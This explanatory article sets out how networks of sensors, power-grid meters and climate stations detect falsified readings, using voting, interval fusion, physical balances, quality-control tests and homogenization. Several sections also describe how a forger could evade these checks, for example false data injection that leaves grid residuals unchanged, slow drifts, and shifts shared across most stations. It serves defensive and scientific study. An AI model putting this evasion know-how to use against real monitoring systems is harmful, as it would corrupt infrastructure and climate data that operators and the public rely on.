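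Stations that only need to agree approximately on a temperature still need an honest majority of more than two thirds. This follows from a result by Lamport and colleagues about generals who only have to attack within ten minutes of each other. Approximate agreement does take fewer messages than exact agreement. In a method that Ao and colleagues review, each station collects all 30 readings, drops the nine highest and nine lowest, averages a selection of the rest and sends out the result for another round. Each round at least halves the gap between honest stations' values. If they start 2 °C apart, five rounds and fewer than 5,000 messages bring them within about 0.06 °C.

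With signed orders, loyal generals can agree despite any number of traitors, provided nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter a signed order unnoticed. Boris can't convince Anna that a loyal commander ordered a retreat, because he has no signed order to show her. If a traitorous commander signs two different orders, Anna and Boris exchange them, see that he signed both, and fall back on the same default.

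Agreement only ensures that everyone uses the same input, as Lamport and colleagues note, and a signed reading can still be false. If 20 of the 30 stations signed false readings, the ten honest ones would all hold the same 30 numbers and calculate the same wrong median. So signatures raise the number of false stations the network can tolerate from nine to 14, the most it can have while honest stations are still a majority.

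These results also assume that messages between honest parties arrive, and that receivers know who sent each message and notice when one is missing. If every route between two honest stations passes through false ones, even signatures can't guarantee that the two stations will agree.

The number 3f + 1 applies to the parties that must agree, which need not be the instruments. If 30 thermometers each report to four data centres, the centres can compare the readings they received from each thermometer, even if one centre is false, and then take a median that withstands up to 14 false thermometers. Yin, Tian and colleagues (2026) use a similar arrangement in *CRSF*. Their system combines encrypted readings on four servers, one of which may be false and collude with false sensors. There is a separate limit on false sensors, which must make up less than a third or a half of the total, depending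 on the calculation.

### Combining intervals

The methods above treat each reading as a single number. Marzullo's method instead uses the instrument's known accuracy to treat each reading as an interval, such as 0.8 to 2.8 °C, that should contain the true value. If at most f of n instruments are false, at least n − f intervals contain the true value. The method therefore finds the lowest and highest temperatures that at least n − f intervals cover, and reports the range between them.

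Ao and colleagues give an example with five sensors, one of them false, which can stand for thermometers on a cold morning. The four honest ones report 2.7 to 6.7 °C, 0 to 3.2 °C, 1.5 to 4.5 °C and 0.8 to 2.8 °C. The false one reports 1.4 to 4.6 °C. The middle of the scale looks like this:

| Temperature range | Intervals that cover it |
|---|---|
| 1.4 to 1.5 °C | 3 |
| 1.5 to 2.7 °C | 4 |
| 2.7 to 2.8 °C | 5 |
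| 2.8 to 3.2 °C | 4 |
| 3.2 to 4.5 °C | 3 |

With f = 1, the true temperature must lie where at least four intervals overlap, so the method reports 1.5 to 3.2 °C. Any interval that doesn't overlap this range must be false. The false interval here does overlap it, so the office can't tell which thermometer is false, but the range it gets is still correct.

The Brooks-Iyengar algorithm, which Richard Brooks and Sitharama Iyengar published in 1996, starts with the same count but also produces a single best estimate. It keeps the three stretches that at least four intervals cover and takes their midpoints, which are 2.1, 2.75 and 3.0 °C. It then averages the midpoints, weighting each by the number of intervals that cover its stretch (4, 5 and 4), and gets about 2.63 °C.

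The weights help when the false thermometer sends different intervals to different centres. Suppose it sends a second centre the interval 20 to 23 °C. At that centre, only the honest intervals overlap, between 2.7 and 2.8 °C, so its estimate is 2.75 °C. The two centres' estimates differ by about 0.12 °C, compared with 0.40 °C if each had used the midpoint of Marzullo's range.

This advantage shrinks in larger networks with more false sensors. Ao and colleagues derive a limit on how far apart the algorithm's estimates can be. It is 69% of the corresponding limit for Marzullo's method with five sensors and one false, but 96% with 30 sensors and nine false. Temprana Alonso, Shirani and Iyengar (2022) show in *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* that agreement also trades off against accuracy. For example, centres that always report the same fixed number agree perfectly but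 provide no information about the weather.

How useful Marzullo's range is depends on the share of false instruments:

- **Below one third**, the range is never wider than the interval of at least one honest instrument.
- **From one third up to one half**, it can be wider than any honest interval, though never wider than two of them end to end. Suppose the true temperature is 22 °C, two honest thermometers report 20 to 22 °C and 22 to 24 °C, and a false one reports 20 to 24 °C. Two intervals cover every point from 20 to 24 °C, so the method reports a range twice as wide as either honest one. A fourth, honest thermometer reporting 21 to 23 °C would cut the range to 21 to 23 °C.
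- **At one half or more**, the forger can make the range as wide as they like. With five thermometers and three false, two overlapping intervals are enough to count, so two false thermometers that agree on 60 °C stretch the range all the way to 60 °C.

Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, used proof-checking software to confirm that the range contains the true value as long as no more than f instruments are false.

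Rushby prefers a later method by Schmid and Schossmaier because small changes in the readings change its result only slightly, whereas they can make Marzullo's range jump. With f = 1 and intervals of 20 to 21, 20 to 22 and 22 to 24 °C, Marzullo's method gives 20 to 22 °C. If the last interval moves up by a hundredth of a degree, it no longer touches the second, and the range shrinks to 20 to 21 °C.

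Ordinary errors also count toward f. An interval of 1.5 °C either side of the reading covers three standard deviations of noise at each of the 30 stations, but on about 8% of days at least one honest station's interval will still miss the true value. Badly placed instruments cause trouble more often. Iyer and Iyengar (2026), in *Quantum-Enhanced Distributed Sensor Fusion*, examined readings from 54 temperature sensors in a laboratory and found four near the walls, apparently by windows, that ran consistently warm. Nobody had falsified them, but in a vote the accurate sensors would have to outnumber them as well as any forgeries. So f has to exceed the number of stations a forger might control, to allow for honest errors.

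### Who gets a vote

All of these rules depend on the share of false instruments, which a forger can raise without altering another reading, for example by excluding honest instruments. If nine of 30 stations are false and one server decides which readings count, that server could declare 12 honest stations missing. The nine false stations would then make up half of the remaining 18. Yin and colleagues found this weakness in an earlier system for combining encrypted readings. In their own system, the four servers must agree on which sensors take part, and missing sensors count towards the limit on false ones. The whole process took about a second with up to 261 sensors.

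The other way is to add false instruments. In an open volunteer network, where anyone can register a weather station online, a forger can use a program to register 30 stations that don't exist and send believable readings from each. If the network has 30 honest volunteers, the forger then controls half the votes. Signatures don't prevent this, because the program can create a separate key for every invented station.

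Douceur (2002) named this problem in *The Sybil Attack* and showed that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, one party can always pose as many, except under conditions he considers unrealistic. One of these is that all participants have roughly equal resources. A network could give every station a demanding calculation at the same moment, so that an ordinary volunteer's computer couldn't answer for 30 stations, but a forger with 30 times that computing power would still pass.

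*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* concludes that only trusted certification could eliminate the problem completely, and that it requires an authority to make sure each participant has exactly one identity. Douceur did not explain how an authority would do that. It is at least possible for weather stations, because an inspector can visit a site and see whether a thermometer is there. National weather services choose and install their own stations, so only someone who controls the official list can easily add invented ones. Volunteer networks rarely have the money to inspect every site, and a large membership doesn't protect every place equally. In a valley with three honest volunteer stations, adding three invented ones would make half the local stations false, even if the network has 10,000 members elsewhere.

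## What can be checked when instruments measure different things?

Voting needs several instruments that measure the same thing, but many places have only one of each. A valley may have one river gauge, one rain gauge and one reservoir level sensor. Their readings are still connected because water is conserved, so rain that falls in the valley must be stored there, flow out or evaporate. Physical laws like this one let an analyst predict one reading from others. A forger who changes one reading must therefore also change others to keep them consistent with the law.

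### Three meters at a pipe junction

Suppose a water main, A, splits into two branches, B and C, with a flow meter on each pipe. A full pipe cannot store any more water, so the flow through A must equal the combined flow through B and C. The table gives the readings in litres per second, leaving out noise.

| Case | A | B | C | A − B − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True flows | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| One false meter | 100 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
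| Two meters falsified consistently | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

In the second case, the forger has lowered B's reading by 10, so the balance is off by the same amount. If each meter has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 litre per second, the balance has a standard deviation of about 1.7. An alarm set at three standard deviations, or 5.2, would catch this falsification more than 99% of the time.

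The balance doesn't show which meter is false, because A could be reading 10 too high, or either B or C 10 too low. A second balance can help. If B splits downstream into D and E, each with its own meter, a false reading at B makes both balances fail, and B is the only meter in both. But if D were false instead, only the second balance would fail, and D and E would be equally suspect.

In the third case, the forger controls both B and C and has shifted 10 litres per second from one reading to the other. The pipes could carry the flows these readings show, so no calculation using only the three readings can expose the change. Bhattacharjee and Das describe the same trick with electricity meters. A forger who lowers some customers' readings and raises others' by the same total passes any check that compares total inflow with total outflow, and the second group pays for electricity the first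 group used.

The extra meters on D and E make B harder to falsify, since the forger now has to change at least three readings. They don't make C any harder to falsify, since the forger can still do it by changing only A and C.

### The blind spot in a power grid

Power grids use the same idea on a much larger scale. Operators need to know the state of the whole grid, which they describe mainly by the voltage at each bus, a point where lines meet. They estimate it from meters using the model

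z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of meter readings, x is the list of unknown quantities that make up the state, and e is the noise. H is a table of numbers that converts any state into the readings it should produce. Engineers calculate H from the grid's layout and the electrical properties of the lines.

The meters outnumber the unknowns, so the readings rarely fit any state perfectly. Software finds the best-fitting state, x̂, giving more weight to more accurate meters. It then calculates the residuals, z − Hx̂, and raises an alarm if their combined size exceeds a limit. Engineers set the limit to give a chosen false-alarm rate.

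The pipe junction fits this model. It has three readings and two unknowns, which are the flows through B and C. When only B's reading is false, the best fit is 96.7 for A, 53.3 for B and 43.3 for C. Every reading is 3.3 away from its fitted value, so the test raises an alarm, but the differences don't show which meter is false.

Engineers had assumed that large false readings would leave large residuals. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this isn't always true. Suppose the false readings differ from the real ones by exactly the amount, Hc, that some change c in the state would have produced. The best fit then moves by c, and the residuals are

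(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

These are the same residuals as before the falsification, however large c is.

The 30 thermometers are a special case with one unknown, the regional weather, so the only falsification that leaves their residuals unchanged is an equal shift at all 30. A grid is more exposed because each unknown affects only nearby meters. In simulations of a standard 300-bus test network, Liu and colleagues found that falsifying just 10 of the 1,122 meters was usually enough for a forger to change one chosen unknown by any amount.

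Doing this to a real grid would be difficult. In a longer article with the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) note that the forger must know the grid's current layout, which changes often because of maintenance and breakdowns. Normally only the control centre has that information, and many of the meters are inside protected substations. Experienced operators might also notice something odd.

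Their model was linear, a simplification that becomes less accurate for large grids. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, simulated the full nonlinear model and found the same blind spot. A forger who knew the model exactly could shift the estimated voltage angle at one bus (a measure of the voltage's timing) by 4° without setting off the residual test. In a simpler simulation, forgers who knew only part of the network were the easiest to catch, because they made large changes that were inconsistent with each other.

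*Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* (Bobba et al., 2010) shows how to close the gap in the linear model. Operators must protect a basic set of measurements, which is just enough of them to determine the whole state. At the pipe junction, any two meters form a basic set. If the forger can't alter A or B, any change to C breaks the balance. If only A is protected, the forger can still move reported flow between B and C. In a grid, too, true readings from a basic set fit only one state, so false readings elsewhere must conflict with it, though noise can hide small conflicts.

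In a grid with 300 buses, the linear model has about 300 unknowns, so this defence would require operators to protect about 300 of the 1,122 meters, even though a forger needs to compromise only 10. The thermometers have a single unknown, so one protected station would be enough to reveal a large shift across the region.

### Recovering the true state

A protected set lets operators notice the falsification. Sometimes they can also recover the true state without knowing in advance which instruments to trust. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out when this is possible. In their model, the system changes over time by a known linear rule, honest sensors have no noise, and the forger can make up to q sensors, the same ones throughout, report anything.

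Recovery is possible if and only if any two different states would give different readings at more than 2q sensors at some point during the observations. Suppose a forger can falsify two sensors, so q is two, and only four sensors would read differently in a wet valley than in a dry one. The valley is dry, but the forger makes two of the four report what they would in a wet valley. Two sensors now fit a dry valley, two fit a wet one and the rest fit both. The data are consistent with either state if two sensors are false, so an analyst can only guess. A fifth sensor that also responded to the difference would break the tie.

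Two states can't differ at more sensors than exist, so 2q must be less than the total number of sensors. This means fewer than half of the sensors can be false, which is the same limit as for voting among instruments of the same kind.

Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues (2026) show in *Sparsity in control problems* that an equivalent condition is for the remaining sensors to still determine the state after any 2q sensors are removed. Otherwise, two states could produce the same readings on the remaining sensors and differ only on the 2q removed ones, which would allow the tie above. Detecting an attack only requires that the state remain determined after any q sensors are removed, according to *Sensor Attack Detection Method for Encrypted State Observers* (2025).

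The pipe junction meets the condition for noticing one false meter but not the condition for recovering from it. An analyst can work out any one lost reading from the other two, but can't replace two lost readings. With two meters on B, two on C and one on A, the analyst could lose any two and still calculate every flow, so those five meters are enough to recover from one false meter. Without the balance, the utility would need three meters on each pipe, or nine in total.

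A change in the regional weather affects all 30 thermometers, so q can be as high as 14, which is also the number of false stations the median can tolerate. The 300-bus grid has 1,122 meters, but some of its states differ at only 10 of them, so a single set of readings can't guarantee recovery from more than four false meters.

Observing for longer can help if the state changes in a known way. Fawzi and colleagues proved that, with enough successive readings, almost all systems of the kind they studied can tolerate the maximum number of falsified sensors, which is just under half. "Almost all" refers to systems with rules chosen at random, but real networks have structure, and a change in one valley may never affect the gauges in the next. Calculating the exact number a particular network can tolerate is also hard, because the straightforward method can mean testing every possible subset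 of the sensors, and 30 sensors have more than a billion subsets.

The guarantee originally assumed noiseless sensors, but *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) reports that Pajic and colleagues later extended it to noise and errors in the model. The analyst still needs a good model of how the system changes, which is easier to get for a machine than for the weather.

### Possible but unusual

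False readings that obey every physical law may still describe an unlikely state. Electricity demand follows regular patterns, for example, so a grid operates in a small part of the range that physics allows. Hoque and colleagues built a test that learns this normal range and compared it with one that forecasts the next state from recent ones. They set both tests to give false alarms about 5% of the time.

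The forecasting test caught sudden changes but missed most of the slowest attacks, in which the forger raised a voltage angle by only 0.02° at each step, because the forecast gradually adapted to the false trend. On a 14-bus network, it caught 10% of these attacks, while the normal-range test caught all 50. On a larger and more realistic 118-bus network, the forecasting test caught 14% and the normal-range test caught 48%.

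A forger may be able to learn the normal range too. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) deals with forgers who use past measurements to learn how to falsify readings, without being told how the grid works. A checker who relies on the same measurements will find it hard to tell these attacks from normal variation. The proposed defence therefore also uses the checker's knowledge of how the lines connect.

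Fang, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation*, found a similar weakness in AI systems that check sensors tracking a moving object. These systems learn what realistic paths look like, so they accept a realistic path that the object didn't take. The team added a second AI model that predicts what a genuine sensor should report about the object's actual path, and rejected sensors whose reports didn't match. When the forger didn't know about this check, the estimates were as accurate, to two decimal places, as those of a system given the list of false sensors. For forgers who did know, the team added further checks that greatly reduced the worst-case error but made the estimates slightly less accurate when nobody was attacking. All of these checks depend on training data that nobody has falsified, and a network's operator can't assume they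 have such data if someone may have been falsifying its readings for years.

### Balances in the environment

Power engineers have a diagram of every line in the grid, but environmental scientists rarely have anything so complete. A river basin is like a pipe junction with many unmetered leaks. Suppose 1,000 mm of rain falls on a basin in a year, 400 mm leaves by the river and 600 mm evaporates. If the evaporation estimate is uncertain by 10%, or 60 mm, a forger could add 50 mm to the rainfall record, and the water entering and leaving the basin would still match within that uncertainty.

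Global sea level provides a much better balance. The sea rises mainly because water from land, including melting ice, adds to its mass and because seawater expands as it warms. Radar satellites measure the height of the sea, other satellites detect changes in its mass through their effect on gravity, and thousands of drifting floats measure its temperature. Scientists say the sea level budget closes if the added water and the expansion together match the measured rise.

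Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved closure of the global mean sea level budget from observational advances*, found that the measured rise in sea level matched the sum of its separately measured causes to within 0.18 mm a year for 2005 to 2023, when the sea rose by 3.94 mm a year. If a forger had halved the rise in the satellite record, the gap would have been nearly 2 mm a year, about 11 times as large. But a change of 0.18 mm a year, equivalent to about 65 billion tonnes of water a year across the world's oceans, would be hard to distinguish from the existing mismatch.

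Part of the uncertainty comes from the limits of satellite measurement. *A scalable Bayesian framework for modern sea-level inference* (2026) points out that satellite coverage is incomplete near the poles. Satellites also measure the height of the sea surface, not the depth of the water, so analysts have to allow for vertical movement of the sea floor.

Other analyses have found that the budget stopped closing around 2016. Possible causes include the switch to a new pair of gravity satellites, a drift in the radar measurements and warming in deep water that most floats don't reach. Nobody suspects forgery, but like the water utility with one false meter, scientists can see a gap without knowing which measurement is responsible.

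A budget can close even when its parts are wrong, because errors can cancel out, as Barletta, Bordoni and Khan (2026) warn in *Review of Sea-Level Budget Components and Their Consistency in the Recent Literature*. A forger could create such errors deliberately by understating ice loss and sea-level rise by the same amount. That would require altering at least two very different observing systems, which is much harder than altering one.

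An incomplete understanding of the physics can also make genuine measurements look false. *Closure of the sea surface height budget with a Stokes offset* (Callies, de Marez and colleagues, 2025) compared the height of the sea off California with the value implied by pressure and water density. The two agreed only after the team corrected for the way a floating buoy moves with the waves, which makes its average height reading differ by up to 16 cm from that of an instrument at a fixed point. Without that correction, an analyst might have mistaken the mismatch for bad buoy data.

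Physical laws also connect different readings at a single weather station. Warmer air can hold more water vapour, so if someone edited a temperature from 16.9 to 21.9 °C and left the relative humidity alone, the record would imply that the amount of vapour in the air had risen by about 36%, which would be suspicious over 12 minutes. The spike at Charles de Gaulle airport would have passed this check because the humidity reading fell as the temperature rose. Anyone who heats the air around a sensor gets consistent readings without having to calculate them.

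## How do weather and climate services check their observations?

Weather and climate services compare each reading with the station's own history, with other stations and with forecasts. A forecasting centre has to decide within hours whether to use a temperature reading, while climate researchers may search a century of records for a shift of half a degree. These checks detect falsified data only when it looks like an accidental error.

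### Nineteen tests for daily readings

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) maintains the Global Historical Climatology Network-Daily (GHCN-Daily), a collection of temperature, rain and snow records from more than 40,000 land stations. *Comprehensive Automated Quality Assurance of Daily Surface Observations* (Durre, Menne and colleagues, 2010) describes five groups of automatic tests, 19 in total, that run on these records. The tests flagged 3.6 million of more than 1.5 billion values, or 0.24%. The table gives one rule from each group.

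| Group, in order | Tests | Example of a value that the group flags | Share of all values flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic integrity | 5 | A temperature that repeats 20 or more times in a row | 0.0209% |
| Outliers | 2 | A temperature at least six standard deviations from normal for the date | 0.0055% |
| Internal and temporal consistency | 6 | A temperature at least 25 °C above, or at least 25 °C below, those of both the day before and the day after | 0.2068% |
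| Spatial consistency | 3 | A departure from normal that differs by at least 10 °C from those at all nearby stations | 0.0094% |
| Final consistency | 3 | A daily minimum above the highest accepted maximum for that station and month | 0.0001% |

The order matters because each test ignores values that an earlier one has flagged. Suppose someone types a minimum of 40 °C instead of 4 °C on a day with a maximum of 12 °C. A test that compares the two would flag both, but an outlier test run first can flag only the minimum and keep the correct maximum. The spatial tests come late so that obvious errors at neighbouring stations don't distort the comparison.

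The integrity tests mostly look for signs of bad data handling. One flags days when the maximum and minimum are both exactly 0 °C, because people sometimes use zero to mark a missing value. Others look for temperatures outside the world records of −89.4 and 57.7 °C, or for two months with identical readings. At Balmaceda in Chile, the tests flagged a rainfall total of 51.1 mm that appeared 162 times between 1973 and 1976. The duplicate-month test would also catch a forger who copied last July's temperatures into this July, but changing a single day would evade it.

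Two outlier tests come next. One sorts all the temperatures that a station has recorded in a given calendar month and flags any that lie beyond a gap of 10 °C or more. The other compares each temperature with what is normal for the date. For example, the usual minimum at Thule, Greenland, in mid-June was −1.2 °C, with a standard deviation of 2.43 °C. The test flagged a reading of −19.4 °C on 12 June 1975 because it was 7.5 standard deviations below normal.

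The internal and temporal tests account for about 85% of all flags. They detect contradictions, such as a maximum below the minimum, or new snow when the temperature never fell below 7 °C that day, the day before or the day after. They may catch a forger who changes one number but not the related ones.

Two of the spatial tests compare a station's temperature with those of up to seven other stations within 75 km. The first predicts the station's reading from its neighbours' readings, based on how the stations compared over about two months. It flags a reading that differs from the prediction by at least 8 °C and by an unusual amount for that station. The second is the 10 °C rule in the table, which also uses the neighbours' readings from the previous and following days in case the weather reached them at a different time. The third spatial test flags reported snow when the neighbouring stations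 were too warm for it.

The last group of checks compares values with the station's full record. On the Norwegian island of Jan Mayen, the highest accepted January maximum was 9.5 °C, so two minimums above 10 °C recorded in January 1929 could not be right.

These limits can let large falsifications go undetected. In the running example of 30 thermometers, 8 °C is 16 times the daily noise. If someone added 3 °C to one day's maximum, about the size of the suspicious jump in Paris, the altered reading would usually pass all 19 tests. A longer falsification could be even larger, because the first spatial test would treat a constant shift over the full two months as a normal difference between the station and its neighbours.

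### Choosing the limits

Durre and colleagues set wide limits because GHCN-Daily is meant partly for studying extreme weather, and a strict test can delete real extremes. They required that at least four out of five values flagged by each test be real errors.

In *Strategies for Evaluating Quality Assurance Procedures*, Durre, Menne and Vose (2008) show how to choose the limit above which a test flags a value, using a test for excessive rainfall. The test divides each day's total by the station's 95th percentile, the amount that only 5% of wet days exceed at that time of year. They sorted the suspicious values by this ratio and examined ten at random from each range, spending about five minutes on each value. They consulted neighbouring stations, scans of the observers' paper forms, hurricane tracks and local newspapers. They then estimated how many flags would be wrong at each possible limit.

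| Flag rainfall above this multiple of the 95th percentile | Values flagged | Estimated share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 276 | 3% |
| 9 | 403 | 10% |
| 8 | 524 | 19% |
| 7 | 709 | 30% |
| 6 | 1,190 | 50% |

GHCN-Daily's limit for daily precipitation is 9 times the 95th percentile, or 5 times on days when the average temperature is at or below freezing. Lowering the limit from 9 to 6 would flag 787 more values, but about 557 of them would be genuine. One of the genuine values is the 488 mm of rain, 8.7 times the 95th percentile, recorded at a Texas station as Hurricane Fern came ashore in 1971.

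The team examined about 2,000 values for the whole system and estimated that 1–2% of the system's flags were wrong. At five minutes per value, this would take one person roughly four weeks, which is little work for a dataset of this size.

In GHCN-Daily, the false-positive rate is the share of flags that are wrong. It differs from the false-alarm rate, which is the share of genuine values that are flagged. When all 30 stations in the running example are honest, the false-alarm rate is only 0.27%, but the false-positive rate is 100% because every flag is wrong. GHCN-Daily's false-alarm rate is far lower than the example's, between one in 20,000 and one in 40,000 genuine values.

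The number of errors the tests miss is harder to estimate. Durre and colleagues examined 125 values that had passed every test and judged two of them, both snow depths, to be wrong. That sample is too small for a reliable estimate across 1.5 billion values. If one in 400 of the values that passed were wrong, the tests would have missed more errors than they found.

Manual review is also vulnerable to forgery. The reviewers counted a flagged value as genuine if it looked plausible, since they usually had no way to find out the true value. If the tests had flagged skilfully forged readings, the reviewers might have treated those flags as mistakes and loosened the tests' limits.

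### Comparing readings with a forecast

Forecasting centres can also compare a reading with their own model's prediction. Several times a day, they merge new observations with a short forecast to estimate the current state of the atmosphere, a process called data assimilation. The forecast covers only a few hours, so it is usually close to the truth, and it includes information from earlier satellite, balloon, aircraft and ground observations.

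The Joint Center for Satellite Data Assimilation (JCSDA), a partnership of US agencies, publishes software for this work. JCSDA's *Generic QC Filters* gives the basic test, which flags an observation when

|y − (H(x) + b)| > kσ

Here y is the observation and x is the forecast state of the atmosphere. H converts that state into what the instrument should read, and b corrects for the instrument's known bias. σ is the standard deviation of the expected error in either the observation or the forecast, and k sets how strict the test is. If σ is 1 °C and k is 3, the test flags any temperature more than 3 °C from the corrected forecast. The software can then reject the reading or give it less weight. One of the examples doubles the assumed error of flagged wind observations, which cuts their weight to about a quarter.

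Comparing observations with a forecast can catch a falsification that comparing neighbouring stations would miss. If all 30 thermometers read 5 °C too high, they still agree with each other but not with a forecast that draws on satellites and distant stations. A shared shift of 0.3 °C would pass this test, because a forecast for a single place is often wrong by more than that. Averaging the differences over several months might reveal the shift, provided the forecast had no similar bias.

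Two features of the test could help a patient forger. If the software estimates b from past differences, it will gradually treat a steady falsification as instrument bias and subtract it. That protects the forecast, but the alarms stop and the false readings remain in the archive. The forecast also starts from an earlier estimate that may have used the same stations, so a forger who changed the readings from many of them a little at a time might shift the forecast too. Researchers have begun to test forecast models with deliberately falsified observations.

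Some centres also limit how much an unusual reading can affect the result. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began using a method called the Huber norm for conventional observations in 2009, according to its *IFS Documentation Cy49r1*. The newer Cy50r1 edition still includes the method's settings. In an ordinary least-squares fit, a reading pulls harder on the estimate the further away it is, so one absurd value can ruin the result. Under the Huber norm, the pull grows only up to a set distance and then stays constant. If that distance is two standard deviations, a reading ten standard deviations away has the same pull as a reading two standard deviations away.

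Keeping unusual readings makes sense when the forecast may be wrong. A few ships or weather stations may be the first to show that a storm is deeper than predicted. But if a forger makes a group of stations report the same false storm, each reading still has a limited influence on the estimate, and together they could shift it.

### Finding jumps in long records

Small shifts that last for years pass the daily tests but matter greatly to climate researchers. Venema, Mestre and colleagues (2012), in *Benchmarking homogenization algorithms for monthly data*, report that western temperature records contain a detectable jump roughly every 15 to 20 years. Changes such as new instruments or a station move cause these jumps, which are often as large as the 20th century's change in climate. Finding and removing them is called homogenization.

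NOAA homogenizes US temperatures with a method that Menne and Williams (2009) describe in *Homogenization of Temperature Series via Pairwise Comparisons*. Suppose a technician replaces the thermometer at station A in June 2010, and the new one reads 0.6 °C lower. The software takes A's 100 nearest neighbours and selects about 40 whose temperatures rise and fall most like A's. It then subtracts each neighbour's monthly temperatures from A's. Weather that affects both stations largely cancels out, so each series of differences is roughly level until June 2010 and about 0.6 °C lower afterwards.

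The software searches each series for the date at which the averages before and after differ most. If chance is unlikely to explain the difference, it splits the series there and searches each part the same way. It also checks whether a gradual trend fits the data better than a sudden jump.

A jump in the difference between readings at stations A and B could come from either station, so the software first counts it for both. If A is compared with three neighbours, B, C and D, and all three differences jump in June 2010, A has a count of three for that date and each neighbour has a count of one. The software attributes the jump to A, removes it from the neighbours' counts, and repeats the process until no station has a count above one on any date. Noise can move the apparent date of a jump by a few months, so the software groups dates that are close together. If A's written history mentions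 a new thermometer at about that time, the software uses the date given there.

The software then estimates the size of the jump from each neighbour that was steady for at least two years before and after it. If three neighbours give −0.5, −0.6 and −0.9 °C, the software takes the median and lowers all of A's earlier temperatures by 0.6 °C to match the new thermometer. It makes no change if it has fewer than three estimates, or if they vary so much that the true jump could be zero.

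This process would undo some falsifications even if nobody suspected them. If someone lowered station A's readings by 0.6 °C from June 2010 onwards, the software would treat the drop like one caused by a new thermometer. The corrected record would show the right trend, but its absolute temperatures would be 0.6 °C too low throughout.

### How well does homogenization work?

Researchers test homogenization on artificial records because they know exactly which errors they added. Menne and Williams simulated 1,000 groups of 21 stations, each with a century of monthly temperatures and up to ten jumps. Their method found 67% of the jumps, and about 7% of the jumps it reported weren't real. Most of the missed jumps were less than half a typical month's variation, so the error in the century-long trends still fell by 84%.

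The method is much less likely to correct a slow drift. In a separate simulation, one station's readings drifted steadily by one standard deviation over its whole record while its neighbours stayed accurate. The software found no jump in 91% of these cases, so it left the drift in place. A forger who changed the readings gradually would have a good chance of avoiding correction, although an analyst could still notice the drift by comparing the station's trend with its neighbours'.

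In *Benchmarking the performance of pairwise homogenization of surface temperatures*, Williams, Menne and Thorne (2012) ran a harder test. Thorne used climate models to create eight artificial versions of the US temperature record, seven of which contained errors. He hid the details from the other two until they had homogenized the data. They used the standard method and 100 versions of it with randomly chosen settings, such as the number of neighbours and the strictness of the jump test.

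In the artificial climate with no errors, none of the versions made enough false corrections to change the national trend. In another, where most stations changed instruments within a few years and many errors pushed the trend upward, the standard version removed more than 95% of the error in the national trend.

The most difficult climate had an average of one jump per station every ten years. Most jumps were small, about 60% belonged to groups that tended to go in one direction, and 40% were missing from the station histories. Every version of the software moved the national trend towards the true value, but not far enough. Williams and colleagues give two likely reasons. The jumps that the software missed tended to go in the same direction, so they left a bias. They also affected the neighbouring stations, which made the corrections for larger jumps too small. A forger could create this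 pattern by making many small changes at different stations on different dates.

Venema and colleagues compared correction methods from several countries in a European project called HOME. They tested the methods on artificial networks of only 5, 9 or 15 stations. Participants used 13 methods to produce 25 sets of corrected data, which they submitted before the organisers revealed the errors in the artificial data. The table shows the typical error in the temperature trend, in °C per century.

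| Data | Single station | Average of a network |
|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 1.19 | 0.53 |
| Best methods applied to every temperature network | 0.32–0.35 | 0.25–0.33 |
| NOAA's method, three versions | 0.61–0.69 | 0.43–0.48 |
| A method that used no neighbours | 2.52 | 1.15 |

The best methods removed more than 70% of the error at single stations but only about half of the error in network averages. Averaging had already reduced the errors that differed from station to station, and comparing neighbours is least effective against the errors that stations share. Without neighbours to compare (last row), the software treated real changes in climate as errors and more than doubled the error in the trends.

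Neighbouring stations are less useful for checking each other when they are far apart, because their weather differs more. Gubler, Hunziker and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of station density on climate data homogenization*, studied this problem for countries with few stations, such as Peru. They removed stations from Switzerland's dense network and homogenized the remaining data with a program called HOMER. Running HOMER fully automatically made the temperature records less reliable, but an expert could improve the records by checking the program's decisions and adding corrections cautiously.

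In *The joint influence of break and noise variance*, Lindau and Venema (2018) show how noise can make the search for jumps almost useless. They simulated differences between two stations, with seven jumps in 100 readings and noise twice as large as the jumps. A score of zero meant a perfect reconstruction of the jumps, and a score of one meant an error as large as making no correction. A standard search scored 0.72 on average, while placing the jumps at random scored 0.76. Making the search stricter worsened its average score.

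The search works better on long records. With the same amount of noise but 1,200 readings, equivalent to a century of monthly data, the error fell to 0.10. Lindau and Venema found about this much noise in monthly data from Germany's dense network, so the search should work on a long German record but could fail on a short one. A new falsification is therefore hard to remove for its first few years, and harder still in countries with sparse networks, where the noise would usually be worse.

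### When every station shifts together

Homogenization misses the same kind of error as the daily check on the 30 thermometers. Lindau and Venema point out that a shift shared by every station cancels out of the differences between stations, however long the record is. The table shows what happens when some of four stations shift by the same amount on the same day.

| | Only A shifts | B, C and D shift | All four shift |
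|---|---|---|---|
| A compared with B, C and D | Jump | Jump | No jump |
| B, C and D compared with each other | No jump | No jump | No jump |
| Station that the software corrects | A | A | None |

The second case is arguably worse than the third, because the software corrects the only unaltered station to match the falsified ones. The same would happen with the 30 thermometers if a forger shifted 20 of them together. Each unaltered station would show a jump relative to 20 others, and each falsified station relative to only ten, so the software would adjust the ten unaltered records. If the forger shifted only ten stations, the software would correct those instead, as long as the shift was large enough to detect. Homogenization therefore adjusts whichever group has fewer than half the stations.

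Legitimate changes to a network are usually gradual. The United States took several years, mainly in the 1980s, to replace most of its glass thermometers with electronic ones, so analysts could compare each new thermometer with neighbours that had not yet changed. A forger with access to a central computer could alter every station's readings overnight, leaving no unaltered neighbours for comparison.

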